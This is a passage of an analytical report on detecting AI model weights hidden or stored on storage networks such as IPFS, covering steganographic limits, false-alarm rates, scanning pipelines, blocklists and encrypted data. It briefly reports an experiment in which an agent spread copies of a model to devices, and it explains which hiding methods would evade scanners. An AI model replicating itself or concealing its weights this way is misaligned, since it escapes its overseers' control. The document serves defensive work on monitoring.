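Padding disguises the length of an encrypted file, but anyone can still see that the file is unreadable. Steganography aims to hide the existence of a secret by placing it inside a cover that still looks ordinary. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) gives the example of a General Electric employee who, in 2018, emailed himself a picture of a sunset with 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden inside. The company's intrusion detection system did not detect them.

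A scanner looks for hidden data by testing whether a photograph differs slightly from others. A short message in one picture may be impossible to detect. Weights are much easier to detect because there are so many of them, and a result called the square-root law describes how much easier.

### Cachin's definition of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a choice between two explanations. Either the file came from the ordinary source of covers, which produces each possible file *x* with probability *P_C*(*x*), or somebody hid data in it, in which case the probabilities are *P_S*(*x*). The measure of security is the relative entropy of the two distributions, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

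D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

This is the average score, in bits, that an ideal likelihood-ratio test would give a file with no hidden data, where a higher score is stronger evidence that nothing is hidden. If *D* is 0, the two distributions are identical and the hiding is perfectly secure.

The divergence limits every possible detector. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share *α* of innocent covers and misses a share *β* of altered ones. Then

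α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D

A detector that never flags an innocent file has *α* = 0, which gives *β* ≥ 2^(−D). With a divergence of 0.1 bits, it must miss at least 93% of altered files. At the same divergence, a detector that may wrongly flag 1% of innocent files can catch at most about 10% of altered ones. This bound holds even for a scanner with unlimited computing power, whereas the definition of sound encryption considers only efficient testers. Actual detectors can do much worse than the best performance the bound permits, since nobody knows *P_C* exactly for complex data such as photographs.

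### Why capacity grows with the square root

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) shows a 768 kB bitmap with payloads of up to 512 kB hidden inside it. However, Ker finds that, for imperfect hiding, the amount somebody can hide at a given risk of detection is proportional to the square root of the space available. A cover file four times as large can therefore hide only twice as much data at the same risk.

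The reason is easiest to see in a simplified model that both Ker and Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, use. A cover consists of *n* independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability *p*. Hiding data alters a fraction *f* of them, and an altered bit is 1 with a slightly different probability, *q*. The scanner simply counts the 1s. On average, the hidden data shifts the count by

n × f × (q − p)

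while the count in innocent covers fluctuates with a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p))

At a constant *f*, the shift grows in proportion to *n* and the fluctuation only in proportion to √*n*, so a large enough cover always gives the secret away. To keep the ratio of the two constant, *f* has to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The number of altered bits, *n* × *f*, then grows in proportion to √*n*. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, for example:

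| Cover (bits) | Altered bits | Shift | Normal fluctuation | Ratio | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 million, same fraction altered | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 100 million, same risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The last column extends the argument from this one detector to all of them. For small *f*, the divergence is approximately

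D ≈ n f² (q − p)² / (2 p (1 − p) ln 2)

so it also stays constant when *f* is proportional to 1/√*n*. If *f* shrinks faster than that, every detector ends up close to guessing. If it shrinks more slowly, the simple count becomes as accurate as the scanner likes.

Pixels in a photograph aren't independent. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) proved the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it, assuming that the hiding method alters each element independently of the others. Ker first proved the law for a payload spread over many files, so many small covers are no better than one large one if the scanner examines them together.

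A person hiding data can also encode information in the choice of which elements to alter. Filler shows that this raises the capacity from the order of √*n* to √*n* × log *n*, which still grows far more slowly than *n*.

### Tests on photographs

Ker, Pevný and colleagues were the first to test the law on real hiding methods. They tested three in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), and Filler reprints a result for JPEG images. For each image size, the researchers searched for the largest payload at which a detector still had a fixed error rate. This payload grew as the cover size to the power 0.532 at a 10% error rate and 0.535 at 25%. The law predicts a power of 0.5, whereas capacity proportional to cover size would give a power of 1.

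Vlasov repeated the test with newer hiding and detection methods on two collections, one of 9,539 photographs from a single camera and one of 10,000 from seven cameras. She cropped the photographs to between eight and ten sizes, and increased the payload with the number of pixels *N* in four different ways:

| Payload in larger images | Detector's accuracy in larger images |
|---|---|
| Constant | Fell |
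| Proportional to √N | Roughly constant |
| Proportional to √N × log N | Roughly constant |
| Proportional to N | Rose |

Vlasov concluded that √*N* × log *N* fitted slightly better than √*N*. This is less certain than the main result, because she ran the detector only once for each combination, and by the slopes she prints for the single-camera photographs, √*N* fits better. The tests also favoured the detector, because it trained on images with the same size, hiding method and payload as those it was tested on. A scanner on a storage network would seldom have that information.

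The content of the covers matters as well as their size. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) calls the law unusable as it stands, because a smooth image is much less secure than a heavily textured one. Giboulot and Fridrich (2019), in *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography*, observed the expected scaling in real images, but only after carefully cropping them so that large and small versions had a similar mix of easy and difficult places to hide data. They also found that a version of the law for methods that adapt to image content was not accurate enough at realistic sizes. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, describes the law as robust when used as a rule of thumb, which seems about right given the evidence from photographs.

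### What the law means for gigabytes

If somebody can hide *m₀* bytes in *n₀* bytes of cover at a risk they accept, hiding *m* bytes at the same risk takes

n = n₀ × (m / m₀)²

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 kB fits into 1 MB of covers. A 4.5 GB file, about the size of Llama 3 8B in Q4_K, is 450,000 times as large as that payload. It therefore needs about 450,000², or 2 × 10^11, times as much cover, which is roughly 200 petabytes. That is more than twice the total that Wang and colleagues give for public model hubs.

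| Hidden data | Cover if capacity were proportional | Cover under the square-root law | Cover with the log factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 1 GB | 1 TB | 0.3 TB |
| 768 MB (a small 4-bit model) | 77 GB | 5.9 PB | About 1 PB |
| 4.5 GB (Llama 3 8B in Q4_K) | 450 GB | 200 PB | About 27 PB |
| 16 GB (the same model in BF16) | 1.6 TB | 2,600 PB | About 300 PB |

The starting point is an assumption because the law gives only ratios, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains. Vlasov's experiments provide a measured starting point. In the seven-camera collection, the detector had an error rate of about 20% when each image of 1,792 by 1,344 pixels contained 41,287 hidden bits, or about 5 kB. Based on that figure, hiding 4.5 GB would take some 760 billion photographs of that size, or about 100 billion with the log factor. In the single-camera collection,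 the number of hidden bits per square root of the pixel count was about 1.5 times as high, which would reduce the number of pixels needed by a little more than half.

Vlasov's largest images had about 7 million pixels, and these figures assume that the same relationship holds over at least ten more orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small departure from the exact square root changes the result a lot. With the exponent of 0.535 from the 2008 test, the 200 petabytes become about 37. Even the lowest of these estimates is far more than one person could store without attracting attention.

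Someone could ignore the law and hide the 4.5 GB in 450 GB of covers, at the same density as in the first megabyte. In the simplified model, the ratio of shift to fluctuation would then be √450,000, or about 670, times as high as for one megabyte. A scanner who could detect nothing in a single file would have overwhelming evidence from the whole collection.

But to use that evidence, the scanner has to know which files belong together and combine many weak results into one decision. In 2010, Ker listed finding good ways to combine them among the unsolved practical problems. A scanner that sees only one account's files, or only the slice of a model stored on one machine, has less evidence than the calculation assumes. The scanner also needs a good model of innocent covers, because a slight error in it would add up over 450 GB just as the hidden data does, and could make ordinary photographs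 look suspicious.

Detecting hidden data doesn't show that the data is weights. If the user encrypted it first, the scanner would find only random-looking bytes even after extracting it. Some detectors estimate the length of the hidden data, though, and a total of several gigabytes would rule out most of what people usually hide, such as messages and documents. Size is of little help in detecting small weight files. In the illustration, hiding 10 MB takes only a terabyte of cover, and some adapters that modify an existing model fit in 10 MB.

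### Where the law does not apply

If the person hiding data knows the exact distribution of covers, they can in principle alter covers without changing that distribution. The divergence is then 0 however much cover the scanner examines, and capacity grows in proportion to the amount of cover. Wang and Moulin derive formulas for this capacity in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. At the density in the illustration, hiding 4.5 GB would require 450 GB of covers and would leave no statistical trace.

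Whether anyone can know a cover's distribution exactly depends on the kind of cover. Filler, following Rainer Böhme, distinguishes artificial covers, which come from a known mathematical distribution, from empirical covers, which are measurements of the real world. A photograph is an empirical cover, so the hider and the detector both have to estimate its distribution from a limited number of examples, and their estimates will almost certainly be wrong in some way. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) likewise concludes that all practical hiding in digital media is imperfect. Perfect hiding is also possible without knowing the distribution, by drawing innocent covers until some happen to match the message. This method can't be used for weights because, as Ker notes, it takes so much work that the payload has to be very small.

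Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies in theory. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because the proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and some other models allow capacity proportional to the cover's size. It attributes the difference to differing views of which hiding methods are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) cites a result that allows proportional capacity because the person hiding data can write to the cover, even when the scanner knows exactly what to expect. The bulk argument is therefore strongest for the kind of hiding tested in the experiments, which makes small changes to genuine photographs.

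A more common exception on a storage network is surrounding data that is already encrypted. Sound ciphertext looks like random bits, which are an artificial cover with a perfectly known distribution. Filler called such a source ideal for hiding but rarely plausible, yet it is ordinary on a service where every customer encrypts files before upload. Encrypted weights already look like everything else there, so they need no cover file, and 4.5 GB of weights takes up about 4.5 GB. Recognizing them is then the same problem as recognizing weights in any encrypted file.

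Covers produced by generative models are harder to classify. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so someone with the same model and settings can know the distribution of its output, which is not possible with photographs. If people routinely stored large amounts of such output, the exception for known distributions might apply. But the scanner would compare a suspicious file with what people actually store, which also depends on the prompts they write, the results they keep and the edits they make. Those habits can't be determined from the model. The experiments described here used only photographs, so it is unknown how much of a difference those habits would leave for a scanner to detect.

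Size would still be a problem if the weights were hidden in generated text. Assuming each word could carry five bits, 4.5 GB of weights would need 7.2 billion words.

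## What a positive result is worth across a whole network

Weights are probably rare on most storage networks, so even an accurate test can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when someone scans a whole network.

### From accuracy to probability

Suppose a network holds a billion blobs, 100,000 of which are weights, and the scanner flags 99% of the weights and 0.1% of everything else. Nobody seems to have measured these numbers on a real storage network.

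| | Blobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Everything else | 999,900,000 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000,000** | **1,098,900** |

Only 99,000 of the 1,098,900 alarms are right, or 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easier to add evidence:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds before the test are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm for weights divided by the chance of an alarm for other data, which is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. The odds after an alarm are therefore 990 to 9,999, or about 1 to 10.

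A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 98 to 1. The two tests together flag 98,010 weights and 1,000 other blobs, so 99% of the alarms are right.

This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm from the first test is no more likely than any other non-weight blob to pass the second. Real tests are seldom independent. Embeddings, for instance, will cause false alarms in most tests that look for small numbers centred on zero. The next table assumes that some share of the first test's false alarms always pass the second test too.

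| Share that always fools both tests | False alarms left | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 11,000 | 90% |
| 20% | 201,000 | 33% |
| 100% | 999,900 | 9% |

Tests that overlap by even 1% produce eleven times as many false alarms as fully independent tests. A scanner works better when it combines tests that fail for different reasons. For example, an embedding database can pass a histogram test, but it won't match the numbers in a known model.

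The false positive rate also depends on what people store. Random bytes almost never pass a histogram test, so nearly all false positives must come from particular kinds of data. If floating-point arrays make up 0.2% of blobs and half of them pass, the false positive rate is 0.1%. On a network for climate scientists, where arrays might make up 20% of blobs, the same test would have a rate of 10% and raise 100 million false alarms.

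Scanning chunks instead of files makes this worse. A 400 GB embedding database fills about 1.5 million chunks of 256 kB, and a test that wrongly flags one of them will probably flag most of the rest. This database alone could cause more false alarms than everything else in the example.

For nine out of ten alarms to be right after one test, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 91,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to run the test on about 270,000 blobs that are not weights without a false alarm. The field study of Android apps by Sun and colleagues had no false alarms on 219 apps without machine learning, but that rules out only rates above about 1.4%. On a billion blobs, a rate of 1.4% would produce 14 million false alarms.

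### Most weights are harmless

A correct alarm shows only that a blob holds weights, not that anything is wrong. Nearly all correct alarms would probably come from lawful copies of public models or of their fine-tuned versions.

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 weight blobs are a real concern, because somebody stole them from a developer or a self-replicating program put them there. Two independent tests would leave about 99,000 alarms, including 98 of those 100. A flagged blob would then have a 99% chance of being a model, but only a 0.1% chance of being one of the 100 that are a concern.

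If a replicating program uses a public model, more tests on the weights can't distinguish its copy from a hobbyist's. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, the agent installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device, and those files could be identical to a hobbyist's copy, differing only in how they got there.

Content tests are better suited to finding stolen weights, provided the developer helps. The developer could give storage providers a hash of each tensor without revealing the weights. An accidental match would be so unlikely that the base rate would hardly matter. But the hashes would not match thoroughly modified copies, and a developer can supply them only for its own models.

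### A scanning sequence

Some tests need only a few bytes and others need a large reference collection or a person, so it makes sense to run the least demanding tests first and pass on only the blobs they can't classify. Early tests should miss as few weights as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because a later test can remove a false alarm but can't recover a blob the scanner has discarded.

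For the example network, a sequence could look like this:

1. **Header.** Read the first 64 KiB of every blob. This identifies most labelled model files, and also photographs, documents and other common types that the scanner can set aside. Suppose 100 million blobs remain.
2. **Small samples.** Read 4 KiB from each of three places in the remaining blobs and test the numbers. Each sample holds 2,048 BF16 weights, far more than the test needs to rule out random bytes.
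3. **Matching.** Compare one 256 kB piece of each flagged blob with known models.
4. **A different statistical test.** Run it on a larger sample of whatever matched nothing.
5. **Human review.** Give the rest to a person.

If the first two steps together perform like the test in the example, they leave 1.1 million alarms. Suppose also that 99% of the weights come from public models and that the matching step recognizes all of those.

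| Step | Blobs examined | Data read |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 1 billion | 66 TB |
| Small samples | 100 million | 1.2 TB |
| Matching | 1.1 million | 0.3 TB |
| Different statistical test | 1 million | 1 TB |
| Human review | 2,000 | 165 hours at 5 minutes each |

Matching accounts for about 98,000 of the 99,000 correct alarms and none of the false ones, which leaves 990 unpublished models and 999,900 blobs of other data. The share of alarms that are correct therefore falls from 9% to 0.1%. Without the fourth step, a reviewer would have to check a million blobs, which would take more than 83,000 hours.

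If the fourth step is independent of the second, it leaves about 2,000 blobs, half of them models. If 20% of the false alarms get through both tests, it leaves about 202,000, or nearly 17,000 hours of review. How well the sequence works therefore depends more on whether those two tests are independent than on the cost of reading the data. A reviewer can't recognize a network by looking at its weights, and would mostly check file names, neighbouring files and the account.

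Reading the 66 TB takes only 18 hours at one gigabyte per second. On hard disks, the time depends more on the billion separate reads than on the volume. One disk that manages 100 reads per second would need 116 days, but a provider could spread the work over 1,000 disks and finish in under three hours.

An outsider on IPFS has a harder job, because the default software sends whole chunks. A billion chunks of 256 kB come to about 262 TB. Trautwein and colleagues found that three quarters of their test retrievals from Europe took less than two seconds, including the time to find the host. At two seconds each, with 10,000 requests running at once, a billion retrievals would take a little over two days. This estimate is optimistic, because much of the content will have gone offline and failed requests also take time.

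### Who could run it

A billion is a realistic number for IPFS. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2024) logged about 300 billion requests from mid-2021 to January 2024 and found about a billion different identifiers in them. An outsider with similar logs would have a list of identifiers to check, but only for content that somebody had requested.

The list would also go out of date quickly. In the traffic that Balduf and colleagues recorded, the vast majority of identifiers appeared on only one to three days. A scan would have to run continuously and fetch new content within a day or two.

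The companies that host the data are in a better position to scan it. In the 2023 study, nearly 95% of the sampled content had at least one provider in the cloud, and 23% had only cloud providers. About 1% of providers appeared in roughly 90% of the records. A fairly small group of hosts could therefore have scanned most of the requested content. Removing it would have been harder, because about 77% of it had at least one provider outside the cloud.

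Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, crawled the network 360 times in April 2026 and found an average of 8,166 nodes that they could reach and fully list. The comparable figure for 2023 was 17,991. They also showed that the routing tables of just ten nodes are enough to estimate the share of nodes in a given country or cloud, typically to within 10% of the true share. Tracking where the nodes are now takes little effort, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 measurement of where the content is.

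A smaller network may be easier to cover. Cloud companies usually have no right to inspect their customers' disks, so pinning services and storage platforms are more likely to do the scanning. Balduf and colleagues found that two such platforms, web3-storage and nft-storage, accounted for much of the traffic that announces content.

### Lists of blocked identifiers

Once someone has identified an unwanted file, others can use its identifier to refuse to serve it, without running any tests. Protocol Labs, the company that has contributed most to the IPFS software, started the main IPFS blocklist, badbits, in 2021. It had over 410,000 entries when Sokoto and colleagues studied it. Each entry is a hash of an identifier, so operators can check requests against the list without the list directly showing people where to find the content.

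An identifier match is precise because two different files will practically never share an identifier. Blocking by network address is much less precise. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, from OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, found that blocking a small number of addresses during football matches affected more than 500,000 domains, many of them unrelated to piracy.

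But a list contains only what somebody has reported. Protocol Labs added half of the accepted identifiers within 24 hours, yet content had been on the network for an average of 713 days before it was listed. The reports also needed checking. Protocol Labs accepted over 60% of the emails it received but rejected most of the identifiers in them, because copyright agencies tended to send long, unverified lists.

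The list also works only where an operator applies it. In January 2024, Sokoto and colleagues sent requests for listed content to public gateways:

| Gateway operator | Share of listed content blocked |
|---|---|
| Protocol Labs | Nearly 100% |
| Large content delivery networks | About 18% |

The second figure is probably out of date, since Cloudflare, which ran one of the largest of these gateways, announced in May 2024 that it would hand its gateway traffic over to the IPFS Foundation's gateway (Cloudflare, 2024). People who run their own node don't need a gateway. Kubo, the main program for running a node, can apply a blocklist, but its developers ship it with none enabled and leave the choice to the user.

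Internet carriers can't easily fill the gap. *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025) found that a large network could block only 0.5% to 8% of identifiers for everyone by dropping the IPFS traffic that passes through it.

A blocklist could therefore make a known file of stolen weights harder to download through the popular gateways. It wouldn't delete the file, and it wouldn't cover a fine-tuned version until somebody found that too. Listing an openly published model would achieve very little because people could still download it from an ordinary model hub.

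### Ciphertext and the base rate

If data is soundly encrypted, any practical test on the bytes flags weights and other data of the same length equally often. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the data holds weights. If one encrypted blob in 10,000 holds weights, a flagged blob still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding them. Running more tests doesn't help, because their combined likelihood ratio is also 1.

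A file's length can provide a little evidence that it is an encrypted copy of a particular model. Among a million unrelated files of 15.5 to 16.5 GB, a search by length for Llama 3 8B would produce about 40 accidental matches if the header length were unknown. If the provider also held ten encrypted copies of the model, one match in five would be right. Most providers would probably want better evidence before acting against a customer, and that evidence would have to come from outside the file.

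A provider could require customers to declare what they store, for instance when the files are very large and encrypted, and reserve the right to close an account over a false declaration. The provider can't check a declaration against ciphertext, so someone storing stolen weights can lie. The rule mainly helps later, by giving the provider clear grounds to act when other evidence shows that a declaration was false.

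An investigator who has the key can settle the question by decrypting the file and running the ordinary tests. With client-side encryption the provider has no key to hand over, so an order has to go to the user. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows authorities to require a person to disclose a key, and refusal is an offence. American courts disagree about whether the constitutional protection against self-incrimination covers passwords. In either country, investigators first need a reason to suspect a particular person and a way to find them. If a program uploaded the file from a machine it had broken into, investigators may trace the account to a victim who never had the key.

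Account records and transfers can supply that reason. A provider sees when an account was opened, how the customer pays, and who downloads the file. If eight household devices that have never used the service each download the same 4.5 GB blob within an hour, the provider should investigate, whatever the blob contains. But base rates matter here too, because a game update also sends the same large file to many devices.

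A machine's reputation is weaker evidence. Karapapas, Polyzos and Patsakis (2023), in *What's inside a node?*, looked up the network addresses of IPFS nodes in two threat-intelligence services and counted an address as malicious if either service had a record against it. Of the 16,783 addresses online in all three of their crawls, 30.5% met this definition, so knowing that an address is counted as malicious helps very little in judging any one file.

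The best evidence is usually on the machine that runs the model, because the decrypted weights normally have to be in its memory, as they were in the Android apps that Sun and colleagues ran. Llama 3 8B in BF16 takes up 16 GB of memory, and running it keeps a processor busy, which the machine's owner may notice. Investigators can therefore often learn much more from the company renting out the graphics processors, or from the owner of a hijacked device, than from the provider storing the ciphertext. They still need lawful access to the machine, and some newer processors can keep memory encrypted even from the owner.

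### Should encryption itself count as suspicious?

The fact that a file is encrypted can be weak evidence that it holds stolen weights, if people with stolen weights are especially likely to encrypt them. Tests on the ciphertext itself add nothing, because their likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose all 100 of the blobs that matter are encrypted, along with a tenth of everything else on the network. Encryption then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10, so finding that a blob is encrypted raises the chance that it is one of the 100 from 1 in 10 million to only 1 in a million.

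That is still close to zero, and a provider that acted on it would flag 100 million blobs to include those 100. The evidence also gets weaker as encryption becomes more common. If half of all ordinary data were encrypted, the ratio could be at most 2.

The people under suspicion would have good reasons to encrypt their data. Many backup programs do it by default, and doctors, lawyers and journalists may have a duty to protect what others tell them. Model developers also encrypt weights to prevent theft, so a rule against unreadable data, though meant to catch stolen weights, would discourage one of the main ways to protect them.

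An innocent customer would also have no good way to answer the accusation. They could prove that encrypted data is family photographs only by decrypting it, and the key may open everything else they have stored. Some people would stop encrypting to avoid the trouble, which would expose them to ordinary thieves.

A provider that had built a scanning system and agreed to investigate unreadable files for the sake of AI safety would also find it harder to refuse requests to scan for other things. Badbits covers phishing and terrorist material, but about 88% of the files on the combined list that Sokoto and colleagues studied were there for copyright reasons, and many were academic papers and textbooks. Governments may also want political information blocked. Karapapas and colleagues recall that people used IPFS in 2017 to share information about the Catalan independence referendum while the Spanish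 government was trying to censor it.

The harm from a stolen frontier model could be large enough to justify a great many false alarms if each blob could be checked for about a dollar. At that price, checking 100 million blobs would cost a million dollars for each of the 100 true positives, and a stolen frontier model could easily be worth more than that. Readable data can be checked for far less than a dollar. Checking ciphertext means demanding a key or inquiring into a customer's affairs, which costs much more, and innocent people would bear nearly all of the burden.

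The reply is more convincing if it claims only that a provider doesn't have to ignore an encrypted file when other evidence points to it, such as a break-in at a developer followed by an upload of the right size from the same network. The break-in and the upload give investigators a reason to ask for account records or a key, whether or not the provider treats encryption as suspicious.
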